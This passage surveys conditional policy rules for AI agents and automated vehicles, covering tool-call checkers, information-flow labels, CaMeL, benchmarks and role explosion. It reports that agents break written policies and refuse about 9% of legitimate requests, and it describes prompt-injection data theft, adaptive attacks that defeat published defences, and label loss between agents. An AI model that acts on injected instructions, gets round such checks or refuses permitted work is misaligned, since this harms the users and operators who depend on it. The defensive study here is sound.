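Each rule in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) allows or forbids one tool when the arguments of the call meet certain conditions. In the paper's running example, the agent may read only the 20 most recent emails and may send Slack messages only to a user called `alice`. The software checks the `forbid` rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so the agent can try something else.

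Each condition in Progent concerns a single argument, and all the conditions in a rule must hold. A rule is therefore a plain list of conditions for one tool, and any dependence between arguments comes from combining rules. For the payments, one rule could allow up to €200 to any account and another up to €5,000 to the accounts of approved suppliers. For the emails, a `forbid` rule could combine the folder that holds customer records with addresses outside the company's domain. A limit that varied continuously with another argument would need a long series of rules, as it would in Shakeri's grammar for vehicles.

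Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which an attacker tries to divert the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 39.9% of tests without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attacker's success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

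Another defence in the AgentDojo test removes the tools that a task does not need but ignores tool arguments, so comparing it with Progent comes close to a direct comparison between lists and conditions. The agent completed fewer tasks with this defence than with Progent, and more attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues explain that the defence must either block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

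A language model wrote the rules for each task, so these results depend on the quality of the rules as well as on the checking. GPT-4o is also an old model. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to divert, and Progent reduced the attacker's success rate against it from 6.8% to 0.5%.

A rule can also do something other than allow or refuse a call. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a set of conditions and a response. In one example, when the agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a family member, the software prompts the user to confirm, much as a Level 3 vehicle can prompt a human to take over.

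Wang and colleagues write rules for household robots and self-driving cars in the same language. A robot may pour water onto a houseplant but not onto a laptop. One driving rule covers a car that exceeds 30 km/h in fog or rain, and the car complied with it in every run.

The robot carried out between 0% and 79% of the hazardous instructions without AgentSpec, depending on the type of hazard, and none with it. AgentSpec also lowered the robot's success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results are good evidence that the language can express such rules but weaker evidence that people would think of the right ones in advance.

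### Rules in the instructions and rules in software

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the instructions the model receives before it starts. The model can then apply the rule sensibly in cases nobody foresaw, but it can also break the rule. Software outside the model can block a forbidden call even if the model makes it.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three benchmarks. The agent changes flight bookings for customers in the airline part of τ²-bench, acts as a car's voice assistant in CAR-bench, and works with medical records in MedAgentBench. The agent always had the full policy in its instructions, and in some runs software also checked its tool calls.

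| Test and model | Runs that broke a rule, instructions only | Tasks completed, instructions only | Tasks completed, with software checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

No run with the checks broke a rule, but this was inevitable because Hong and colleagues counted only violations that their software could detect and block. The effect on completed tasks, which is more informative, was positive in all four rows, though only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. The MedAgentBench gain was not significant when measured against the 64% of tasks the agent had completed with the benchmark's original, more general tools.

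Hong and colleagues think the checks help because the error message shows which rule the agent was about to break. The agent can then correct itself instead of finishing with the wrong result.

Some checks required changes to the tools. The airline's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number, which does not show who is asking. The new version also requires the customer's identity, so the software can confirm that the ticket belongs to that person. Six of the 16 airline tools needed extra arguments of this kind.

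Software could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements in the three policies, and 88 of those needed only simple checks. The remaining 33 requirements mostly concerned tone, invented facts, the order of a conversation or common sense. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A check for the exact word "compensation" would miss a customer who asked for money back for a ruined holiday.

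Newer models follow written rules better but still make mistakes. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, built a test in which every violation uses a permitted tool, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of them. The rules include limits on amounts, access only to one's own records, and approval by two people. Without the policy, Claude Sonnet 5 carried out the forbidden action in more than 98% of cases where a request called for one. With the policy in its instructions, it did so in 13–15% of cases, and it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

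Shang and colleagues then trained a separate model to check the calls. It let through about 8% of the violations and blocked fewer legitimate requests than Claude Sonnet 5 had refused. A model like this is useful when a policy exists only in ordinary language, but a few lines of code would enforce the payment limit more reliably.

### When the deciding fact is missing

A rule is of little use if neither the model nor the software can determine whether it applies. Wu and Gong gave five models office tasks in which the tools did not show who was allowed to see a document or whether a contact still worked there. The models had instructions to work fast and not ask unnecessary questions, and they broke the company's policy in 95.3% of the risky cases.

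Adding general rules to the instructions reduced this to 40.7%. These rules stated that some documents were only for human resources, but the file names still did not show which ones. In one case, the restricted document was called "Team Reference Sheet".

Software had the same difficulty. A filter that examined only visible text, such as mentions of salaries, caught 40% of the violations. A checker with access to the hidden facts caught 88% and raised five false alarms in 296 safe runs. For some of these cases, the checker also needed a record of what the agent had read earlier.

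This suggests that moving a rule from the instructions into software is not enough. The company in the email example also has to label its customer records and keep a reliable list of inside addresses. Wu and Gong's checker is designed to prompt the user for any missing fact it needs, which seems better than guessing.

### Breaking a rule and failing a task

Few benchmarks test whether agents follow rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety benchmarks and found only seven with requirements precise enough to check. The best-known rule-following benchmarks are in the τ-bench family, where an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. One airline rule forbids the agent to help cancel a trip that the customer has already partly flown.

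The agent passes a task if the airline's database ends in the right state and the agent's answers meet any further checks. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench require a refusal and 26 require a change. An agent can therefore fail by making a forbidden change, by refusing a permitted one, or by booking the wrong flight without breaking any rule. An agent that refused every request might pass many of the 24 refusal tasks, but it would be useless to customers.

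Claude Fable 5 ranked first on OpenRouter's *tau2 bench airline* page on 29 October 2026, with 79.9%. The other 20.1% of tasks are not necessarily rule violations, and some failures may come from errors in the benchmark. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench reports known problems in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Hong and colleagues used a corrected version of τ²-bench.

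Failures can also be hard to notice. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a cheap model's failures on the airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. They added checks that compare each proposed change with the current booking before the tool carries it out. These checks reliably stop the violations they cover, but the agent can still fail to do what the customer asked.

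Two recent papers measure violations separately from task success. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled runs from τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, because the existing labels mostly recorded outcomes. The paper found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models are small, so these rates are weak evidence about the best agents.

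*LEANGUARD* (2026) counts violations in two ways. A program finds every call that breaks a formal version of the policy, and a language model judges whether a run broke the policy as written. The program is exact but misses violations of rules that nobody has formalised. The language model can check for those too, but it may misjudge them.

In τ-Banking, the newest member of the family, which *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced, the agent also has to find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents. Published results for the leading models were around 25%, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026). The best reached only about 40% even when they received the key documents at the start, so searching for the rules is only part of the difficulty.

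The main score in τ-Banking is stricter than these figures because it counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all k attempts. If attempts were independent, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each one would succeed four times in a row only 41% of the time. For a company that handles the same kind of request every day, this score is more useful than the result of a single attempt.

### Rules that are too strict or wrong

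Developers may worry that detailed rules will stop an agent from doing useful work. The robot in Wang and colleagues' experiment did complete slightly fewer safe tasks. A test of automatically written rules had more worrying results.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used language models to turn a policy for medical records into Cedar rules. The policy had 88 requirements, and Hong and colleagues had written software checks for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues replayed the earlier runs and found that, on ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules would have blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, even with the 23 checks already in place.

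Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to their rules' broader coverage of the policy. But none of these tasks was meant to provoke a violation, and a hospital could hardly use an agent that almost never updated a record. The two rules that blocked the most calls require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before a change. A live agent might do both after an error message and then continue, but the replay measured only blocked calls, so we don't know how many tasks would have been completed. Mondl and colleagues accept that developers may turn the protection off if policies are too narrow.

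Hong and colleagues' results are the best reply so far, since their checks did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The difference from the robot experiment may arise partly because their software tells the agent what went wrong, whereas the robot's rule about pouring stops the task. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tries to prevent excessive caution by requiring its checker, a language model, to apply the conditions that the policy sets for each tool, "adding none it does not state".

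Coarser rules can block more than conditional ones. Without the conditional email rule, the company would have to stop the agent from emailing customer records to anyone or from emailing outsiders at all.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Language models make mistakes too. When OpenAI's o1 wrote rules for the household robot, 95.56% of the tasks the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules flagged only 70.96% of the hazardous tasks.

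In Shi and colleagues' system, a language model proposes updates to the rules while the agent works. A program applies an update automatically if it allows nothing new, and otherwise asks the user for approval. Only 6% of the updates in their tests needed approval. This check limits the damage from a bad update, but a careless user can still approve one, and it does not correct mistakes in the original rules. Automated analysis can find some of those mistakes before the agent starts work.

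Other mistakes are in how the attributes are defined. If the company defines "inside" as any address on its own email domain, the rule will stop the agent from sending customer records to colleagues at a newly acquired subsidiary. It will also let the agent send them to a temporary contractor with a company address. To fix either problem, the company would have to correct the definition of `recipient_inside`, but the Cedar rule would stay the same.

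## Which agent permissions are acceptable separately but not together?

Suppose the company's agent reads a supplier's web page, opens a customer record and then emails the supplier. The company allows all three actions. Its rule about customer records stops the agent from attaching the record to the email, but not from typing the record's contents in the message. To detect this, the software has to check the agent's earlier actions as well as the contents of the current call.

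### One client in each industry

Security engineers first wrote rules about sequences like this for people. A financial analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans should not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this principle into a rule a computer can apply. The policy groups files by company and puts competing companies into the same "conflict of interest class". An analyst may read the files of only one company in each class, and may choose which.

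Their example has one bank and two oil companies. A new analyst has read nothing, so any first request is acceptable.

| Request | Already read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Nothing | Allowed |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Allowed, because the two do not compete |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refused |
| Oil Company A again | Oil Company A, Bank A | Allowed |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the software would have refused access to Oil Company A's files instead. The software therefore needs a record of which files each person has opened. With that record, the rule is an ordinary combination ban on having read both companies' files.

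A firm could avoid keeping the record by assigning each analyst one company per class in advance. With three classes of three companies, there are 27 possible assignments. But the analysts then can't choose their companies, and the assignments are hard to change later. If an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over the files, the list of permissions doesn't show whether the colleague has already read a competitor's.

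Information can also get around the wall through a third company's files. One analyst reads Oil Company A's plans and copies them into Bank A's files. A second analyst, who works for Oil Company B and Bank A, reads the plans there. Neither analyst has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid anyone to write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential files. The rule is severe because an analyst with two clients can't write to either client's files.

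The rule also applies to the human user rather than to each program the user runs, because one person could otherwise open competing files with two programs. The same problem would arise if a user had two AI agents and the software kept a separate record for each.

### Different people or the same person

Separation of duty requires different people to carry out two steps. For example, one employee prepares a payment and another approves it. Binding of duty requires the same person to carry out both steps. For example, the same clerk might have to check a caller's identity and change the caller's address.

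With two employees, Ann and Ben, there are four ways to assign two steps.

| First step | Second step | Separation of duty | Binding of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | Rejected | Accepted |
| Ann | Ben | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ben | Ann | Accepted | Rejected |
| Ben | Ben | Rejected | Accepted |

A plain list can keep only one of the two accepted assignments in either case. The loss grows with the number of employees. With ten employees, there are 100 possible assignments, and separation of duty allows 90 of them. In a list, the preparers and approvers have to be named separately, and the two groups can't overlap, so a list allows at most 25 assignments, with five employees in each group. Fixed roles are easy to check, though, and a firm may decide that 25 is enough.

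What counts as a different person is less clear for AI agents. If one agent prepares a payment and a second agent running the same model approves it, a misleading invoice could easily fool both. A human approver seems safer. The software also has to keep a record of who carried out the first step until the second one happens, possibly days later.

### The lethal trifecta

Language models can follow instructions in the text they read, even when a stranger wrote them, so an attacker can put instructions in a web page or an email that an agent will read. The programmer Simon Willison named this attack "prompt injection".

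*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and external communication. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content that direct the agent to send out the private data. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three capabilities.

Users can create the combination without noticing because they add tools one at a time. Willison criticises the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. A single tool can also have all three abilities. One for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

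Willison advises removing one of the three, and he thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove. He distrusts products that try to detect malicious instructions, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere later found strong support for this view. They adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, as Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers*.

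### At most two of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule. It also borrows from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Under that guideline, code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's three properties are slightly broader than Willison's.

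| | Willison's trifecta | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exposure to untrusted content | Can process untrustworthy inputs |
| B | Access to private data | Can access sensitive systems or private data |
| C | Can communicate externally | Can change state or communicate externally |

An agent may have at most two of these properties in a session. A new session starts with a fresh context window, the text the model works from. Meta gives an example of each pair.

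| Properties | Example | How the developer limits the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details | The user confirms every booking and payment |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses websites and fills in forms | The browser runs in isolation, with little private data |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems | Software filters the agent's inputs by author |

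The rule also allows the three combinations with one property and the one with none, so it allows seven of the eight. Like the earlier example with a two-unit safety margin, it bans three values only when they occur together, so rules about pairs of properties can't replace it.

An agent that needs all three properties may still run under supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Treating supervision as a fourth yes-or-no attribute gives 16 combinations, and the rule rejects only the one with all three properties and no supervision.

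This exception depends on people reading what they approve. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve roughly 93% of permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. The approval rate may be reasonable if most requests are harmless, but the loss of attention is a weakness. Meta also warns that users may confirm actions without checking them.

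### Are the remaining pairs safe?

Willison liked Meta's rule because "change state" covers harms other than theft. But he objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change state may do damage even if it has no access to private data.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter for the user's security, such as files in a test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

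The reply answers the objection, but it makes B and C overlap. An agent that can edit a company's public website has C because it can change the site, and B because the site is important. A developer who took B to mean only private data would miss that the agent has B, and might let it read strangers' messages without supervision. Developers therefore have to consider what an agent could damage as well as what it could reveal.

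The other two pairs carry risks too. An agent with A and B could pass false information from a web page to its user, which Meta treats as less serious. An agent with B and C could make a damaging mistake without any attacker, which Meta's rule is not designed to prevent.

### Switching abilities off during a task

An agent's properties can change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access, then permanently switches off external communication before it opens internal systems. The developer has to choose the right ability to switch off, because blocking further browsing would still leave the web pages the agent has already read in its context.

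| Stage | Counting only current abilities | Counting what the agent has read |
|---|---|---|
| Browses the web and fills in forms | A and C | A and C |
| Then stops browsing and opens customer records | B and C | A, B and C |
| Or stops communicating and opens customer records | B | A and B |

Software that checked only the agent's current abilities would accept the second row, even though the agent's context might already contain an attacker's instructions. Once an agent has property A, the software therefore has to count that property for the rest of the session.

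Starting a new session clears the context but not the agent's files. If an agent saves notes from a web page and reads them the next day, the second session contains a stranger's text even though the agent hasn't opened the web in that session. Bank A's files create the same gap. The software can close it by attaching the record to the data.

### Labels that follow the data

Sandhu writes in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* that the Chinese Wall policy "requires some kind of dynamic labelling". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, using a system called FIDES. FIDES labels every piece of data with who may read it and whether it is trusted.

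When an agent combines data, the software combines the labels. If R₁ and R₂ are the permitted readers of two files, the permitted readers of a summary of both are R₁ ∩ R₂. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read the summary. The summary is trusted only if both files are.

A model's output can depend on anything in its context, so the simplest version gives each output the combined label of everything the model has read. The software then lets the agent send information only if every recipient is permitted to read it, and take consequential actions only if the whole context is trusted. For the company's agent, the labels might change like this.

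| The agent reads | Permitted readers of its output | Trusted? | Email a supplier? | Delete a file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Everyone | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| Then a customer record | Employees | Yes | Blocked | Allowed |
| Then a stranger's email | Employees | No | Blocked | Blocked |

This catches the agent that types a customer's details into a message, because the label covers everything it writes after opening the record.

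A new source can remove permitted readers but never add any, so an agent can do less and less as a task goes on. Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Progent, with GPT-4o as the agent. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
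|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the basic agent, which had no checks. No attacks succeeded against either agent with checks after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

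In three of the four groups, FIDES completes more tasks than the basic agent with checks because it keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. When a tool returns such text, the software stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The model can then use a tool to send "stored email 1" to Ann without reading the email. A second model, which has no tools, can summarise stored text if necessary.

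Some tasks require the main model to use information from the text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, which leaves almost no room for an attacker's instructions. Costa and colleagues did not test this feature.

Travel tasks were the exception, partly because the policy already allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. GPT-4o also had trouble using the stored names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

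Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates the two models more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's first model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second model, without tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. Other software runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call.

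An attacker's text can therefore change a value in the plan but can't add a step. Suppose the plan is to find Bob's address in some messages and send him a note. A false message could supply the wrong address, but a policy can block the note because the address came from an untrusted source.

In some tests, this protection greatly reduces the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. In a comparison by *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of banking tasks with its policies switched on, about half its rate without them. Both papers present systems that compete with CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL to the test, so these figures may understate CaMeL's usefulness.

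More precise policies can recover much of the loss. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. Under a FIDES-style policy, which blocks consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text, the agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks. With rules for individual actions and arguments instead, it completed 62.5%. Such rules could still let an agent that had read a stranger's email pay a supplier if the amount and account number came from the user.

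### How labels get lost

Labels work only while they stay attached to the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that when CaMeL's program fails and the model tries again, the new attempt starts without labels, even though the error message may depend on untrusted data. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk, but this does not guarantee safety.

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent included database text in its instructions to another, which treated the text as a request from its own user. Malicious text in the database could therefore change the second agent's plan.

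The paper proposes sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In its tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with separate channels. Because the last two figures are so close, the three-agent example is better evidence of the problem than the benchmark. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but the reduction was modest with the strongest models.

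Kim and colleagues store each file's label with the file, so an agent that opens it in a later session inherits the restrictions. Their system, Flowsh, controls agents that use a shell, a program for running typed commands. A single command can read many files, so Flowsh monitors which ones the command opens. It holds back changes to files until they pass the checks or the user approves them. It blocks forbidden network requests before they leave, because a request can't be taken back once sent.

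Flowsh also interrupts users less often. Kim and colleagues compared it with a permissive sandbox, which restricted the agent using fixed lists of files and web addresses and asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. Fewer approval requests should make it easier for people to give each one proper attention.

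Even complete labels do not stop every leak. If an agent emails a supplier only when a certain customer is in debt, the email reveals the debt even if it is blank. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would mean blocking almost every visible action after the agent reads anything private.

Some rules concern the order of an agent's actions rather than the data it has read. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from a network, which software can enforce with a record of earlier approvals. In another, the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket. Refusing tool calls can't enforce that rule, because an agent breaks it by failing to act. CaMeLoT can check the agent's plan against both rules before work begins.

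### How far does the comparison with vehicles hold?

An agent's own actions change what it may do next. Opening a customer record is acceptable, but it can make sending the next email unacceptable. By contrast, the shuttle does not cause rain, and driving through an afternoon shower does not make a dry night unacceptable.

The difference is one of degree. ISO's two-minute limit on heavy rain also depends on the past, and a harvester changes the height of the crop it drives through. In both fields, developers can record the relevant history as an attribute, such as minutes of continuous heavy rain or whether the agent has read untrusted text. The rule then applies to a combination of current values, as the shuttle's rule does. But the rain counter returns to zero when the rain eases, while the agent's label lasts until the session ends or somebody approves the data for wider use.

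Agents have more control over the order of events than automated vehicles do. An agent that has to pay a known supplier and read the day's emails can make the payment first, while its context is still trusted. A shuttle can delay its trip, but it can't control when the weather will be dry.

An attacker who discovers a dangerous combination of an agent's permissions can bring it about deliberately, so its rarity in ordinary use offers little protection. A desert town, by contrast, could reasonably use a crude list for its shuttle because rain is rare there and nobody can arrange a storm.

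## How fast do conditional rules multiply, and what keeps them manageable?

The shuttle has one conditional rule, but a larger service might need dozens. The number of rules developers have to write usually grows far more slowly than the number of combinations of attribute values, which doubles with every yes-or-no attribute. Conditional rules can also be much shorter than the plain lists that would replace them.

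### Combinations, interactions and rules

With n yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ⁿ combinations. OpenODC counts 144 elements in China's GB/T 45312. If each were either present or absent, there would be 2¹⁴⁴ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁴³, far more than anyone could examine.

There are fewer interactions to consider. The 144 elements form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about a month of working days for the pairs and four years for the groups of three.

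The finished definition can be shorter still, because most attributes don't interact. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), by Connected Places Catapult, a British organisation that supports transport innovation, gives a plausible restriction. A vehicle can't operate at night on roads with pedestrians or cyclists unless the speed limit is below 30 mph (48 km/h) or the street has lighting. These five yes-or-no conditions have 32 combinations and form ten pairs. The restriction rules out three of the combinations, and a developer can write it as two bans, one for pedestrians and one for cyclists.

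*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists factors that developers should consider when they validate a self-driving car. It groups them into operating conditions (8 entries), objects and events (17), the vehicle's own manoeuvres (4) and faults (21). Choosing one entry from each group gives 11,424 combinations. Most entries also cover several factors; the one for weather, for example, includes wind, icing and glare.

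Koopman and Fratrik want developers either to exclude each combination of factors from the intended domain or to ensure that the vehicle can handle it. They warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely, because a large fleet will encounter unlikely combinations often. If a combination occurs once in a million hours of driving, a thousand vehicles that each drive ten hours a day will encounter it about once every 100 days. They also warn that a combination can be dangerous even when developers have dealt with each of its factors separately.

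A single rule can cover many combinations, so each one doesn't need a separate decision. A ban on rain at night rejects a quarter of all combinations of yes-or-no attributes, whether there are two attributes or 144. A narrow domain also reduces the number of combinations. If a shuttle's fixed route removed half the entries from each of Koopman and Fratrik's four groups, only a sixteenth of the combinations would remain.

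### Ten bans or 1,024 lists

A single plain list can't describe the shuttle's domain, but two can if the shuttle may run whenever conditions fit at least one of them. One list covers dry weather by day or night, and the other covers daytime in any weather. Together they cover everything except rainy nights.

Suppose the developers add a ban on driving through roadworks in heavy traffic. They now have two bans but need four lists.

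| List | Weather and light | Roadworks and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry, day or night | No roadworks, any traffic |
| 2 | Dry, day or night | Light traffic, with or without roadworks |
| 3 | Day, any weather | No roadworks, any traffic |
| 4 | Day, any weather | Light traffic, with or without roadworks |

In general, n bans of the form "not (Aᵢ and Bᵢ)", where no attribute appears in more than one ban, take n lines to write. Replacing them with plain lists takes exactly 2ⁿ lists.

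A set of 2ⁿ lists is enough. For each of the n pairs, a list can require either Aᵢ or Bᵢ to be absent and leave the other free, which gives 2ⁿ possible lists. Every accepted combination lacks at least one condition from each pair, so at least one list accepts it. No list accepts a forbidden combination.

At least 2ⁿ lists are needed. The bans allow all 2ⁿ combinations that have exactly one condition from each pair. Any two of these combinations differ in at least one pair, where one has Aᵢ and the other has Bᵢ. A list that accepted both combinations would have to allow both Aᵢ and Bᵢ, so it would also accept a forbidden combination in which both are present. Each of the 2ⁿ combinations therefore needs its own list.

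| Bans on separate pairs | Lines as bans | Plain lists needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The forbidden region needs only n lists, one for each ban. The first contains every combination with both A₁ and B₁, whatever the other attributes are, and the rest follow the same pattern. The domain itself is therefore simple enough to describe briefly by what it excludes, even though a description of what it includes would be very long.

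### When bans are the longer form

The same argument can work against bans when the accepted and forbidden regions are swapped. Suppose a vehicle has ten ways to find its position, each requiring a sensor and a matching map, and it may drive when it has both for at least one of them. Ten permissions describe this domain, but a developer who could only write bans would need 1,024.

Sometimes both bans and plain lists are long. Suppose a vehicle can handle any two of ten difficult conditions but never three, like the earlier system with a safety margin of two units. Bans take 120 lines, one for each group of three conditions. A plain list takes 45, one for each pair of conditions that may occur together. In a language that supports counting, the same rule takes one line, "at most two of these ten".

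The growth to 2ⁿ lists also depends on the bans having no attributes in common. If ten bans each combine night with one other condition, such as rain, roadworks or unlit streets, two lists are enough. The day list allows everything, and the night list excludes all ten other conditions. Developers estimating how many lists they need should therefore look at which attributes the bans share as well as at the number of bans.

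No notation can give every domain a short description. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible domains. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ texts are shorter than 1,000 bits, or about 125 letters, so any given language can describe fewer than one domain in 16 million that briefly. The limits of real vehicles, however, are far from random. If light rain reduces how far a camera can see, heavy rain will usually reduce it more, so a single threshold can cover both.

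### Role explosion in access control

Security engineers faced a similar problem in assigning permissions to employees. In role-based access control, a company defines roles such as teller or auditor, assigns permissions to each role, and gives each employee one or more roles. This works well when permissions depend mainly on a person's job. If permissions also depend on the time of day, the company may need separate teller roles for during and outside working hours.

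Kuhn, Coyne and Weil write in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (2010) that "role explosion" can produce thousands of roles in a large organisation. In the worst case, n yes-or-no attributes require 2ⁿ roles. Attribute-based rules may also need up to 2ⁿ entries, but their number grows more slowly when a few short conditions are enough. In one of the paper's examples, a bank admits tellers between 7:30 a.m. and 5 p.m., and admits supervisors and auditors during the same hours if management has authorised them. Two rules cover this, so the bank doesn't need a separate role for each combination of job, time and authorisation.

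Attribute-based rules are easy to add but can be harder to review than roles. A set of roles can take months to design, but afterwards a manager can look up a role and see what it permits. To find out what one employee may do under attribute-based rules, a reviewer might have to run a large set of them in the same order as the system does. Kuhn and colleagues think this can make it impossible to determine how much damage someone in a given job could cause. In a language like Cedar, where prohibitions always override permissions, the order doesn't matter, but the reviewer still has to consider every rule that might apply.

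One recommended approach combines roles with rules. In one example, four of a company's ten attributes rarely change, such as a person's position or office, and six change often, such as the time of day. The company uses the four stable attributes to define at most 16 roles and the other six to write at most 64 rules, for a total of at most 80 entries instead of 1,024.

The employee receives only permissions that both the role and the rules allow, so this saving depends on the two groups of attributes being independent. If auditors may work at night but tellers may not, the rules about time have to depend on the role. In the worst case, there are again 16 × 64 = 1,024 cases.

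The mixture also has the advantage that its rules can only take permissions away. A company could give its AI agent an "invoice agent" role that lists the most it may ever do, then add rules that block payments to unapproved suppliers and block emails after the agent has read untrusted text. Someone who reads only the role will overestimate what the agent can do, but won't miss any permission it has.

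### Giving up some safe conditions

The simplest way to avoid conditional rules is to use one plain list that covers less than the intended domain. For the shuttle, this meant "dry only", which kept 75 of the 90 percentage points of wanted service hours, or 83%. Losing the other 17% may be acceptable for a single ban.

The losses compound when there are several bans. Suppose there are ten, each on a separate pair of conditions that occur as often as rain and night in the invented town, and that different pairs are independent of each other. A single safe list would keep 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%, of the wanted hours. If the list lost only 1% of the hours per ban, as in the desert town, it would still keep about 90%. A single safe list therefore works well only when the conditions are rare, though there can be many of them.

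With continuous attributes, a single limit can be far more wasteful. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculate how much space a vehicle should leave behind the one ahead. They use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas that Mobileye, then part of Intel, developed for automated driving. When both vehicles travel at speed v, the minimum gap in most situations is:

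d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

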